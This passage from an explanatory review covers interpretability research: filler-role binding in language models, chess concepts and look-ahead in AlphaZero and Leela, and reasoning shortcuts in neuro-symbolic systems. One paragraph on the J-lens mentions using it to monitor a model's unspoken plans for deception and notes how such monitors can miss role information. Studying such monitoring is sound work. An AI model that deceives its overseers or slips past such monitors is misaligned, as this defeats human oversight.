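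For complex sentences, the decoder was often more accurate on the formula's output than on the real activations it had been trained on. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, these accuracies were 96 and 71 per cent respectively. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the activations follow the formula only roughly, and that the decoder learned to rely on the regular part, which the formula supplies without the noise. They take the result as evidence that networks are only approximately symbolic.

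The formula describes language models only approximately. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, it accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variation in three models designed to represent each sentence as one vector, but only for at least 60 per cent in three ordinary language models. The remaining variation may include information about the sentence that these tests don't use.

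An earlier study seemed to show that language models barely represent who did what to whom. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, compared sentences such as these:

| Sentence | Who saved whom | Construction |
|---|---|---|
| The lawyer saved the author. | lawyer saved author | active |
| The author was saved by the lawyer. | lawyer saved author | passive |
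| The author saved the lawyer. | author saved lawyer | active |

People's judgements of sentence similarity reflected who did what to whom. In four language models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, the overall similarity of the activations reflected the grammatical construction instead. The activations for the first sentence were closer to those for the third than to those for the second.

A code for word order would produce this pattern. The second and third sentences both move "author" forward and "lawyer" to the end, and the second also adds "was" and "by". The result is therefore compatible with a decoder being able to recover the whole sentence from the representation of the full stop. Denning and colleagues also found little sign of the roles in any subset of the units they tested, but some attention heads identified them reliably regardless of the construction. The model therefore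 contains this information, even if it has little effect on the sentence's overall vector.

### Six tasks in GPT-OSS

A decoder trained by researchers can't show what the language model itself uses. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran DISCOVER on GPT-OSS-20b while it performed six tasks, and let the model produce the answers. These are simplified examples:

| Task | Input | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
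| Arithmetic | 7 + −6 × 3 | −11 |
| Syllogisms | No agents are painters. All gamblers are painters. | No gamblers are agents. |
| Running code | a function that adds Q to the front, applied to S, M, V | Q, S, M, V |
| Passive | The spy helped the poet. | The poet was helped by the spy. |
| Present tense | The detective recognized the lawyer. | The detective recognizes the lawyer. |
| Questions | The professor would visit the musician. | Would the professor visit the musician? |

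They did not change the fixed instructions and examples at the start of the prompt. At every later token, they replaced the model's activations in each layer with the output of a formula fitted to that layer.

The most successful scheme assumed that the activations at each token encode that token and all the tokens before it. In "The spy helped the poet", the activations at "helped" would encode the fillers "The", "spy" and "helped". Each role combines the filler's position with the position of the token where the model encodes it. "Spy" has the role "subject noun, encoded at the verb" at "helped" and a different role at "poet". The positions were specific to the task, such as "adjective of the object" in a sentence or "second letter of list x" in code.

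With this scheme, the model performed almost as well as with its own activations. The largest gap was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. With its own activations, the model's accuracy was 76 per cent on syllogisms, 94 per cent on passives and above 96 per cent on the other tasks. Schemes in which each token recorded only itself did worse, so the model seems to store earlier words along with the current one.

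On the three language tasks, roles based on grammar did slightly better than roles based on word order. The grammar scheme also had somewhat more roles, so this comparison alone is not very strong evidence for it. The syllogism result is easier to interpret because the task-specific scheme did better despite having fewer roles (1,772 against 1,956).

### Moving an adjective from object to subject

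If the activations are a sum of pairs, one should be able to change a single pair and leave the others alone. In the letter code, CA is [3, 1]. Subtracting C in first place, [3, 0], and adding B in first place, [2, 0], gives [2, 1], which is BA. The same can be done to a role:

*h*′ = *h* − *W*(*f* ⊗ *r*_old) + *W*(*f* ⊗ *r*_new)

*Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (2019) introduced this kind of edit and called it constituent surgery. It calculates the replacement activation from the formula, whereas activation patching copies it from a second run of the model. The two methods can have nearly identical effects. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* used both to change the subject of a sentence, and the results correlated above 0.999 in three language models.

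Suppose GPT-OSS-20b is asked to put "The economists stopped the polite tourists" into the present tense. To move the adjective, McCoy and colleagues subtract the vector for "polite" as an adjective of the object and add the vector for "polite" as an adjective of the subject. Later tokens also carry information about the adjective, so the researchers make the change in every layer at each token where the formula predicts a difference, using the role for that token. They leave the text of the prompt unchanged. If the edit works, the model writes "The polite economists stop the tourists".

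Edits that moved an adjective from object to subject in this task worked 98.0 per cent of the time. Moving a whole relative clause, such as "who helped the doctor", requires changing many pairs and sometimes making a verb in the answer plural. These edits worked 95.8 per cent of the time, and edits that moved a prepositional phrase worked 89.2 per cent of the time. Changing a filler was similarly reliable. Turning the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 into an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8 per cent of the time. Across 31 kinds of edit, with 100 attempts at each, the average success rate was 90.3 per cent.

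McCoy and colleagues then repeated the edits but changed only the activations at the edited word. Replacing one word with another still worked almost as well, but moving a word to a new role worked much less well. The identity of a word is therefore fairly local in GPT-OSS-20b, while its place in the structure is spread over the tokens that follow. By contrast, a program that stores a sentence as a tree could move an adjective by changing a link or two.

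An adjective that changes its grammatical role usually changes its place in the word order as well, so these edits might have worked by shifting positions in a list. A further test separated the two explanations. In both of these sentences, "popular" moves from fifth place to eighth:

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| The dancer behind the **popular** tutor recognizes the librarian. | The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the **popular** librarian. |
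| The dancer recognizes the **popular** tutor behind the librarian. | The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the **popular** librarian. |

In the first row, the adjective moves from a phrase attached to the subject to the object itself. In the second, it moves from the object to a phrase attached to the object. If only word order mattered, the vector for either edit would work on both sentences. McCoy and colleagues tried both vectors on both sentences in eight variants of this test. The matching vector worked 94 to 100 per cent of the time. The other vector almost never worked on sentences with prepositional phrases, but it worked up to 61 per cent of the time on some sentences with relative clauses. So the edits depend on grammar, though word order seems to account for part of the effect in some constructions.

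### Combinations the formula has never seen

A good fit doesn't prove that the network combines fillers and roles in a regular way. If the vectors are long enough, *W* can act as a table with a separate entry for every pair, and the formula will then fit even a network that stores cats-as-subject and cats-as-object as two unrelated items. McCoy and colleagues showed this with two networks whose codes they knew. One used a tensor product code and the other had a random vector for each pair of letter and position, and DISCOVER fitted both very well.

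The researchers left some pairs out of the data used to fit the formula and tested it on lists that contained those pairs. The formula still worked on the tensor product network but failed completely on the other one. This makes sense because the other network's vectors are random, so the vectors for C in first and second place can't be used to predict the vector for C in third place.

For other networks, they compared the results with the best score possible without regular binding. Suppose the list is A M C D Q W, and the formula has never seen A in first place, C in third or D in fourth. The decoder could place M, Q and W correctly and would have three letters left for three gaps. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to arrange them, so a guess would be right one time in six. With *n* unseen pairs, the baseline is 1/*n*!:

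| Unseen pairs | Baseline |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 17% |
| 4 | 4% |

This baseline is high because it assumes the decoder has information about which letters are present and where the gaps are. No score can exceed it when an input has only one unseen pair, so the evidence has to come from inputs with several unseen pairs.

Nearly all the letter networks clearly beat the baseline, as did the full stops in all seven language models, except in some of the first layers. GPT-OSS-20b beat it in every task but arithmetic, five of the six. In the runs used to choose the settings, accuracy with two unseen pairs was 43 per cent for arithmetic, below the baseline of 50, and at least 94 per cent for every other task. This may be because there are only ten digits and the test excluded three of them from each place in the sum, leaving few examples for learning how a place affects a digit.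 If so, the problem is in the test, but it's also possible that the model doesn't bind numbers to places in the regular way it binds nouns to grammatical roles.

These scores depend on a penalty on the number of dimensions the formula uses for its fillers and roles, which makes it harder for *W* to act as a table. In trials on three of the language models, accuracy on unseen pairs was zero without the penalty and 86 to 90 per cent with it. The result still holds, because no penalty could make a formula predict random vectors.

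These combinations were new only to the formula. All of them were, or could have been, in the networks' training data, so the test doesn't show that a network can handle a new combination, which networks often do badly. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and Linzen (2020) in which networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. They suggest that a network may develop regular codes only for the combinations in its training data.

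### Why a probe for roles can mislead

Linear probes can also find roles, but their results are harder to interpret. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) used sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse, in which either could be the one who acts. The word order and construction varied so that position alone would not reveal who was acting. A linear probe on the full activations at the end of the sentence identified the role 97.5 to 98.9 per cent of the time in three models.

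That accuracy was for pairs of nouns that the probe had seen in training. When they trained it on two pairs and tested it on a third, it was right only 28 per cent of the time, worse than guessing. Dawlah and colleagues attribute this to the set-up of the probe. The letter code shows how such a reversal can happen even when the binding is perfectly regular. Subtracting the second number from the first gives 2 for CA and −2 for AC, so a positive result means that C comes first. If the same rule is used to test whether B comes first in the pair B and C, it is wrong both times, because BC, which is [2, 3], gives −1 and CB gives 1. In a tensor product code, the direction that separates two orders depends on the fillers as well as the roles, so a single direction for "the one who acts" may not exist at the end of a sentence. At the noun itself, the probe carried over only weakly to new pairs,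 with an accuracy of 59 to 64 per cent.

Dawlah and colleagues focused on the J-lens, which reads out activations as words. Some researchers hope to use it to monitor a model's unspoken plans, but a monitor that detects "model", "user" and "deceive" must also identify who is deceiving whom. Using only the part of the activations that the lens reads, the probe identified roles within familiar pairs 57 to 59 per cent of the time, slightly less often than it did using the same number of random directions. Almost all the information about roles was in the part that the lens leaves out. In one of the three models, though, removing the ten most active lens directions at the noun cut accuracy on questions about roles from 99 to 74 per cent, so the part that the lens reads can matter for binding.

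### What a close fit leaves open

DISCOVER can only test roles that a researcher has thought of. In the 2018 study, one kind of network fitted none of the six role schemes tested. It might have used another role scheme, a different type of code, or no consistent code. The last possibility is plausible because the network was only 83 per cent accurate on its own task. The 2019 version of the method learned roles from the data, but McCoy and colleagues later went back to supplying them because they wanted to know how networks represent structure when the structure is fairly clear.

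The results support the broad claim that networks multiply fillers by roles and add up the products, but a good fit doesn't single out one scheme. Bidirectional roles include everything in left-to-right roles, so a formula with bidirectional roles can fit a network that only counts from the left. To find out which roles a network uses, one would have to remove parts of a successful formula until its accuracy fell. Several rival proposals for binding in vectors, such as holographic reduced representations, are special cases of the formula with particular choices of *W*, so a good fit is equally good evidence for them.

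The evidence is limited to six tasks, each of which a short program could perform perfectly, and to sentences built from templates in which the roles are easy to list. Ordinary text has idioms, ambiguity and unfinished sentences, for which nobody has a complete list of roles. Extending the method would also require a lot of computation, since the GPT-OSS-20b experiments alone took more than 3,000 hours on high-end graphics processors.

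Finally, the formula describes the finished activations, not the steps that produce them. A standard transformer has no component that computes a tensor product of fillers and roles. The ABA study offers one clue about these steps. Its abstraction heads copy mostly a word's position rather than the word itself, so a transformer can copy a role separately from its filler. It is still unknown whether heads like these build the role vectors that DISCOVER finds.

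## Chess concepts in AlphaZero, a network joined to a search

AlphaZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible moves. It learned chess by playing against itself, without training on human games, and became stronger than any human player. Chess players have names for many abstract concepts, such as threats, pins and king safety, so researchers can check whether AlphaZero formed the same ones. Because it is a hybrid, they also have to ask whether the network or the search represents each concept.

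### How the network and the search divide the work

The network's input is a chess position *z*, encoded as grids that record where each type of piece stands, plus details such as the right to castle. It has 20 layers, each with 16,384 activations, and two outputs:

*p*, *v* = *f*(*z*)

Here *p* gives a probability for each possible next move, and *v* estimates the result of the game on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, uses both outputs to build a tree of positions:

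1. Start from the current position and follow moves already in the tree, each time taking the move with the highest score.
2. On reaching a position that is not in the tree yet, add it and run the network on it.
3. Use the new *v* to update the average value of every move on the path that led there.
4. Repeat this hundreds of times (800 in AlphaZero's training games), then choose a move according to how often the search tried each one.

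A simple version of the score in step 1 is

*Q* + *c* *p* √*N* / (1 + *n*)

where *Q* is the move's average value so far, *n* is how often the search has tried it, *N* is the total for all moves in that position, and *c* is a constant. Suppose that *c* is 1 and the network gives a quiet move a probability of 0.8 and a queen sacrifice 0.2. After ten tries, the quiet move has been tried eight times with an average value of 0.1, and the sacrifice twice with an average of 0.5. Their scores are 0.38 and 0.71, so the search tries the sacrifice next even though the network thought it unlikely.

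Training then adjusts the network so that *p* moves closer to the search's final move probabilities and *v* moves closer to the game's actual result. The network therefore learns to produce an answer in one step that the search took 800 steps to reach.

It is hard to say where a hybrid system holds a concept such as a threat. Stockfish 8, an engine with a hand-written evaluation, has a function named "threats" that anyone can read and change, but AlphaZero has no equivalent. AlphaZero's search tree is explicit, since every node is a legal position and every link a legal move, and a person could find a branch in which a knight takes a queen. But the tree records only that capture and its value. Nothing in it represents what this capture has in common with a threat of checkmate in another game, so if AlphaZero has a general concept of a threat, it is more likely to be in the network.

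### Looking for human concepts in the network

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, examined the network without the search. Their more detailed preprint, with the same title, appeared in 2021.

"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" defines a concept as any function that turns a position into a number. For example, one function gives 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Some functions came from Stockfish 8's evaluation, which covers features such as mobility and king safety. The researchers wrote another 116 for more specific patterns, such as forks and pins.

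They computed these numbers for positions from 100,000 human games and trained linear probes to predict them from the network's activations, with a separate probe for each concept, layer and saved stage of training. A penalty on each probe's weights made it rely on few activations. As controls, they trained probes on the raw input, on the untrained network and on random labels.

Most concepts were hard to decode until about 32,000 steps into the million-step training run. After that, probe accuracy typically rose quickly over the first layers and levelled off by about the tenth. From 64,000 steps onwards, probes of layers beyond the tenth explained more than 75 per cent of the variation in Stockfish's total score, which combines many concepts. A second training run gave very similar results.

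The order in which concepts began to matter was also familiar. McGrath and colleagues predicted the network's value output *v* from Stockfish's concepts and found that material, the worth of the pieces on the board, became important first. King safety, mobility and threats gained most of their weight after 32,000 steps. Kramnik's judgement is useful independent evidence because he formed it only from games between versions of AlphaZero, before he saw any of these results. He thought the version at 32,000 steps understood material much better than the one at 16,000, and that the main advance by 64,000 steps was in king safety.

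### Where the network represents threats

AlphaZero's representations of threats develop over several layers, partly because each layer combines information only from nearby squares. A single layer can't connect a bishop with a queen at the other end of a diagonal. When McGrath and colleagues split the activations into parts without using labels, one part in the first layer marked diagonal moves of up to three squares. Another, in the third layer, counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square.

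Stockfish's overall score for threats was easiest to decode from an early layer and much harder to decode from later ones. The later layers may have used the information and discarded it, or encoded it in a form that a linear probe can't decode. But whether the opponent could give checkmate on the next move became steadily easier to decode through the network. To represent this, the network has to account for a future move, which the search would normally do.

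McGrath and colleagues examined the largest 0.05 per cent of the probe's errors in predicting Stockfish's total score. In 12 of these positions, the probe's prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. The researchers hypothesise that these errors arise because the two systems search differently. Stockfish searches further when pieces are being exchanged, so its evaluation function doesn't need to account for the next capture. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the captures that remain. If they are right, what a hybrid system's network represents depends partly on what its search doesn't cover.

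### What the probes missed

Some concepts were barely decodable, and many of these involved pawns. The probes may be at fault, because there are usually more pawns than other pieces, and a probe limited to a few activations could miss a pattern spread across many squares. A low score for threats is also ambiguous. Stockfish's function counts threats and weights them by seriousness, so the network could represent the same threats but weight them differently.

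The probes also revealed little about the second half of the network. Few scores rose after the tenth layer, and when McGrath and colleagues searched the later layers without using labels, they could not explain most of the parts they found. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar pattern in a different kind of chess network, a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without an explicit search. They could decode concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in early layers but only 50 to 65 per cent in deeper ones. The deeper layers may use concepts that people don't have, or they may hold familiar ones in a form the probes can't detect.

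The same transformer is rated 2750 in ordinary chess, but Lomasov and colleagues note that it plays closer to amateur level in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions. The rules for moving and capturing are almost unchanged, so a general concept of a threat should still apply. The drop suggests that much of the network's skill depends on familiar arrangements of pieces, though it doesn't show which concepts don't transfer to Chess960.

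McGrath and colleagues did not intervene to test whether AlphaZero uses these concepts, and they explain why a clean intervention is difficult. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from check, changing the position so that the queen can't be captured may put the king in check, which changes a second concept. Editing the activations directly avoids this problem but may produce activations that no real position would, and later layers might then behave unpredictably.

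### Finding concepts that have no name

Testing AlphaZero for human concepts can't reveal the concepts it has that people lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues developed a way to find such concepts in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), later published in a journal as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). They looked for concepts that explain a plan, meaning a deliberate sequence of moves. This required both parts of AlphaZero, because the search supplied the sequences and the network supplied the activations.

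The method works as follows:

1. Collect positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, prefer different moves. These are likely to involve something learned late in training.
2. Run the search on each position. Save the line of play that it prefers and a line that it examined but rated lower, leaving out pairs that it rated about equally.
3. Record the network's activations for every position along both lines.
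4. Find a vector along which the preferred line scores higher than the rejected one at every step.

In symbols, step 4 finds the vector *w* that minimises

|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|

such that *w* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *w* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every step *t*

where *z*ₜ⁺ is the activation vector *t* moves into the preferred line and *z*ₜ⁻ the one at the same point in the rejected line. Keeping the total small favours vectors that use few activations. Taken literally, the conditions also allow a vector of zeros, so the example below requires a gap of at least 1.

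| Move | Preferred line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (4, 2) | (1, 3) | (3, −1) |

The smallest vector that works is (0.5, 0), which gives gaps of 1 and 1.5. The second unit gets no weight because the first is enough. But with only two moves, this vector could easily reflect an accident of one position. Schut and colleagues reduced this risk by adding conditions from rejected lines that branched off later. They also reversed the inequality to find concepts that a plan avoids, such as losing a piece.

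Every vector here comes from a choice between two plans, unlike the features in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. The vector isn't necessarily the reason for the choice, because many other differences between the plans could satisfy the same conditions.

### Teachable and new

Most of the vectors were useless or familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways. They first tested whether they could teach a concept to another network. They found further positions in which each vector separated the preferred line from a rejected one, and called these positions prototypes. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version on fewer than 20 per cent of the prototypes. They trained the student to imitate the final version's move probabilities on some prototypes and tested it on the rest.

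Any lessons from a stronger player might help a student, so the researchers also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students taught with prototypes improved much more, even when tested on random positions. In the examples shown, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes brought a student to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. This teaching test removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

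The second filter was for novelty. The researchers ran the network on positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, and found the main directions in each set of activations. They tried to rebuild each concept vector from a limited number of directions, using each set separately, and kept the vector only if AlphaZero's directions always gave a smaller error than the human ones. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining vectors, leaving about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original vectors.

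A concept that passes this test is new relative to human games, but people may already know it. Grandmasters may understand a plan but rarely get the chance to play it, or avoid it because it is risky against a human opponent. In one of the layers studied, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions and those from human games 7,857, a difference of about 5 per cent, so the two sets of games have much in common.

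The concepts that survived are hard to describe. In one prototype, White's queen and rooks are lined up against a weakened black king, and most players would continue the attack by taking a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen and moves its pieces to the other side of the board. The researchers describe this concept only roughly, as manoeuvres that span the board. In a prototype of another concept, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn advance, then retreats it to the square where a grandmaster would have put it immediately. The pawn's new position weakens Black's king just enough for a later queen sacrifice to work.

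Schut and colleagues say that familiar ideas, such as provoking a weakness, appear here in unfamiliar combinations. As with the truth directions, many descriptions can fit the same few examples, and in this case there is no human word to compare them with.

### The test with four grandmasters

To test whether people could learn the concepts, the researchers worked with four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each studied three or four concepts, and no two studied the same set. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. They never saw a name or description of a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

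| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved, but the result is less certain than the totals suggest. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. If rises and falls were equally likely, the chance of at least 8 rises in 10 changes would be about 1 in 18. Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But given those rises and falls, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain is still more than twice 0.32, but it is much less clear-cut than the reported standard error implies.

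The larger problem is that the study had no control group. The researchers divided the puzzles at random into small sets, so the third set may have been easier by chance. The grandmasters may also have learned to distrust natural-looking moves, whatever concepts they were shown. Schut and colleagues accept that such priming is possible, but argue that players at this level already look for unusual ideas.

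The study with grandmasters lacked a control that the researchers had used in their experiment with student networks, where they compared lessons on a concept with lessons on random positions. The equivalent for people would be to show some grandmasters AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions, then give everyone the same final test. Without that comparison, the study shows that elite players can come to agree with AlphaZero more often after seeing its analysis, but not that they learned the particular concepts the vectors represent. The researchers present the study as a proof of concept, which seems right.

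### Looking ahead without a search

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) found evidence that the network in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, looks more than one move ahead. The earlier results suggested that AlphaZero's network looks at most one move ahead and leaves the rest to the search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela's network without its search. The network alone still plays at a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

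Leela's network is a transformer that processes the 64 squares much as a language model processes words, so each square has its own activations in each layer. The researchers chose 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black must take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move.

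They tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle, they looked for a small change to the board that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's, so that simple rules of thumb were unlikely to explain the difference. They then copied the activations for one square from a run on the altered board into a run on the original. In a second test, they set a single attention weight to zero. This weight controls how much information one head in the twelfth layer carries from the square of the third move (h4) to the square of the first (g6).

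| Change | Drop in log odds of the right move | Starting from 50%, this means |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the third move's square, layer 10 | 1.88 on average | 13% |
| Patch whichever of 61 other squares matters most, layer 10 | 0.55 on average | 37% |
| Zero the one attention weight | over 1.5 in more than a tenth of puzzles | below 18% |

Setting all 4,095 other weights in that head to zero at once had a much smaller effect. The researchers also found heads that follow the moves of knights, bishops or rooks. These heads could help the network work out what a piece would do from a square it has not reached yet. A simple probe predicted the best third move with 92 per cent accuracy.

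The probe alone would be weak evidence, because h4 might stand out for reasons other than a plan. The attention result is much harder to explain that way, since it shows that information about a later move helps determine an earlier one. A threat is similar, because it is a possible later move that matters now. Leela's network therefore seems to represent some threats as future moves, on the squares where the pieces would land.

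However, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move in 83 per cent of these puzzles, compared with 47 per cent of the original collection. This typically happened because the first move sacrificed a piece. The effects were weaker when the two squares differed, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. They also don't know why the square of the opponent's reply mattered less than that of the third move.

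Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests and found that Leela's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. It also processes more than one sequence of moves, although its behavior varies greatly from position to position. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, replaced the network's attention and MLP components with sparse versions that are easier to interpret. They traced pathways for particular tactical considerations and found signs that the network processes several lines in parallel, whereas a tree search adds positions one after another.

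Look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on "forgotten" puzzles, in which the network favours the right move in an earlier layer but not at the end. It concludes that learned priors, or general preferences for certain moves, can override look-ahead. We therefore can't predict that a network will play a good continuation just from evidence that it has worked one out. Outside chess, Bush and colleagues (2025) studied internal planning in a network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

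### Which part holds the concept

Leela's network still does some calculation when the search is removed. This doesn't fit the description of a hybrid such as AlphaZero as a network that supplies intuition and a search that calculates. The network's calculation plausibly comes from training, because a network that learns to predict the outcome of a search can do better by carrying out part of the search itself, if the work fits into its fixed number of layers.

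Unlike the network, the explicit search applies the same procedure to every position, including unfamiliar ones, and can look further if it has more time. An engineer can list every line it examined and see why it preferred one. By contrast, researchers needed thousands of selected puzzles to discover Leela's internal look-ahead, and they still can't predict when the network will use it.

AlphaZero's network and search also depend on each other for the concept of a threat. The search can find a capture that the network overlooked, but the network evaluates the resulting position, and its probabilities determine which lines the search tries first. If the network consistently undervalues a certain kind of threat, the search may choose the wrong move even though every move in its tree is legal and its arithmetic is correct. One could test how the concept is divided between them by editing a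 threat in the network's activations, then running the search for longer and longer. If the search returned to its original move, it would have recovered the threat by itself; otherwise, it would be relying on the network's version of the concept.

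## Networks joined to logical rules: concepts with the wrong meaning

AlphaZero's network passes only move probabilities and a value to its search, so a researcher has to look for its concepts. In other hybrids, the designers name the concepts in advance and the network fills in their values. Training doesn't guarantee that the network uses a label such as "pedestrian" for pedestrians, even though the labels make these systems look as readable as a knowledge base.

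### Two designs with labelled concepts

A concept bottleneck model has two parts, which *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) writes as

*ĉ* = *g*(*x*), *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*)

The encoder *g* turns an input, such as a photograph of a bird, into a score for each named concept, such as "brown back". The head *f* then predicts the answer, in this case the species, from those scores. Designers usually train the encoder on examples in which people have labelled both the concepts and the answer.

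A neuro-symbolic system of the kind discussed here uses rules written by a person instead of a learned head. In DeepProbLog, a well-known example, the probability of an answer *y* is

*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *p*(*c* | *x*), added over every combination of concepts *c* from which the rules give *y*

Suppose the rule for a self-driving car is to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. If the network gives a red light a probability of 0.9 and a pedestrian 0.2, the probability of "stop" is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92, because the car should go only if both are absent.

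Labelling every concept in every image is expensive, so the training data for such systems usually contain only the final answers. The network then has to learn what "red light" means from examples of when a car should stop.

### Four sums and three ways to read the digits

Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, used a small example in which one can work out every possible misreading. The system sees two images of handwritten digits and has to output their sum. A network gives each image a value from 0 to 4, and a fixed rule adds the two values. The training data contain four kinds of pair:

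0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5, 2 + 4 = 6

The first sum forces the network to read images of 0 as 0, and the second then forces it to read images of 1 as 1. Let *d* be the value it gives to images of 3. To get the other two sums right, it must read 2 as 5 − *d* and 4 as *d* + 1. These values stay between 0 and 4 only if *d* is 1, 2 or 3:

| Reading | Image of 2 | Image of 3 | Image of 4 | 2 + 3 | 2 + 4 | 3 + 4 (not in training) |
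|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| *d* = 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| *d* = 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 3 |

All three readings are consistent with every training sum, so adding more examples of these four kinds cannot distinguish them. Truth directions had a similar problem because several concepts fitted the same examples, but here we can list all the alternatives.

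Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog and two other neuro-symbolic systems on these sums. All three got at least 90 per cent of the sums right for digit pairs seen in training, but identified only about 43 per cent of the individual digits correctly. On sums of other pairs, such as 3 + 4, accuracy was barely above zero. The rule for addition was correct, but the network gave it the wrong digits.

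### What determines the number of shortcuts

A reasoning shortcut is a way of getting the right answers from concepts with the wrong meaning. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, defined such shortcuts formally and showed how to count them. Let *g* be the true values of the concepts, *α*(*g*) the values that the network outputs, and *β* the rules that turn values into an answer. For a network that is certain of its outputs, *α* is a shortcut if

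*β*(*α*(*g*)) = *β*(*g*) for every *g* in the training data, although *α* is not the intended reading

The number of shortcuts is the number of maps *α* that the network could learn and that satisfy the equation, minus one for the intended reading. In the digit example, the network can give each of five digits any of five values, which makes 5⁵ = 3,125 maps. Only three satisfy the equation, so two are shortcuts.

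That count assumes the network processes each image separately. A network that processes both images together can assign values to whole pairs, and could swap the two digits. It then has one way to get 0 + 0 right, two ways for 0 + 1, four for 2 + 3 and three for 2 + 4. This makes 24 combinations, 23 of which are shortcuts.

The count therefore depends on the rules, the combinations in the training data, the maps the network can learn, and anything that training rewards besides right answers. In the digit example, adding 2 + 2 = 4 to the data would be enough to remove both shortcuts. The network would have to read 2 as 2, and the other sums would then determine how it reads 3 and 4.

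The driving rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light" gives the same result when the two concepts are swapped. A network that swaps them will therefore choose the right action in every possible scene, so more data would not correct the mistake.

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, review a result by Wang and colleagues (2023) that identifies a safer kind of task. The network must process each item separately in the same way, and the rule must give a different answer for each value paired with itself. Addition meets the second condition because 0 + 0, 1 + 1, 2 + 2 and so on all have different sums. If the training data cover all the pairs, a network that gets every sum right also gets every digit right. Exclusive-or, which outputs 1 when two bits differ, fails the condition because it gives 0 for both 0, 0 and 1, 1. A network can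 therefore read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 and still get every answer right.

For larger tasks, counting by hand is impossible because the number of maps grows extremely fast with the number of concepts. The review describes a program, countrss, that estimates the count before training. It also describes a procedure by Takemura and colleagues (2026) that checks whether a task has any shortcuts. They found that a task has shortcuts if two of its valid readings differ only by a swap of two values. The digit example has no such pair but still has two shortcuts, so the absence of a pair does not rule shortcuts out.

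### Answers compared with concepts

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested DeepProbLog and two systems that use the rules differently. Semantic loss adds a penalty during training when the network's outputs break the rules. Logic Tensor Networks use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true.

They first gave the systems every possible pair of digits and trained each system repeatedly until they had 30 copies of it that were nearly perfect at addition. Depending on the system, between 83 and 100 per cent of the copies learned a shortcut when the network processed both digits together, but none did when it processed them separately. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) also found no shortcuts for sums in ten training runs of a DeepProbLog-style system that used one shared digit reader and random pairs of digits.

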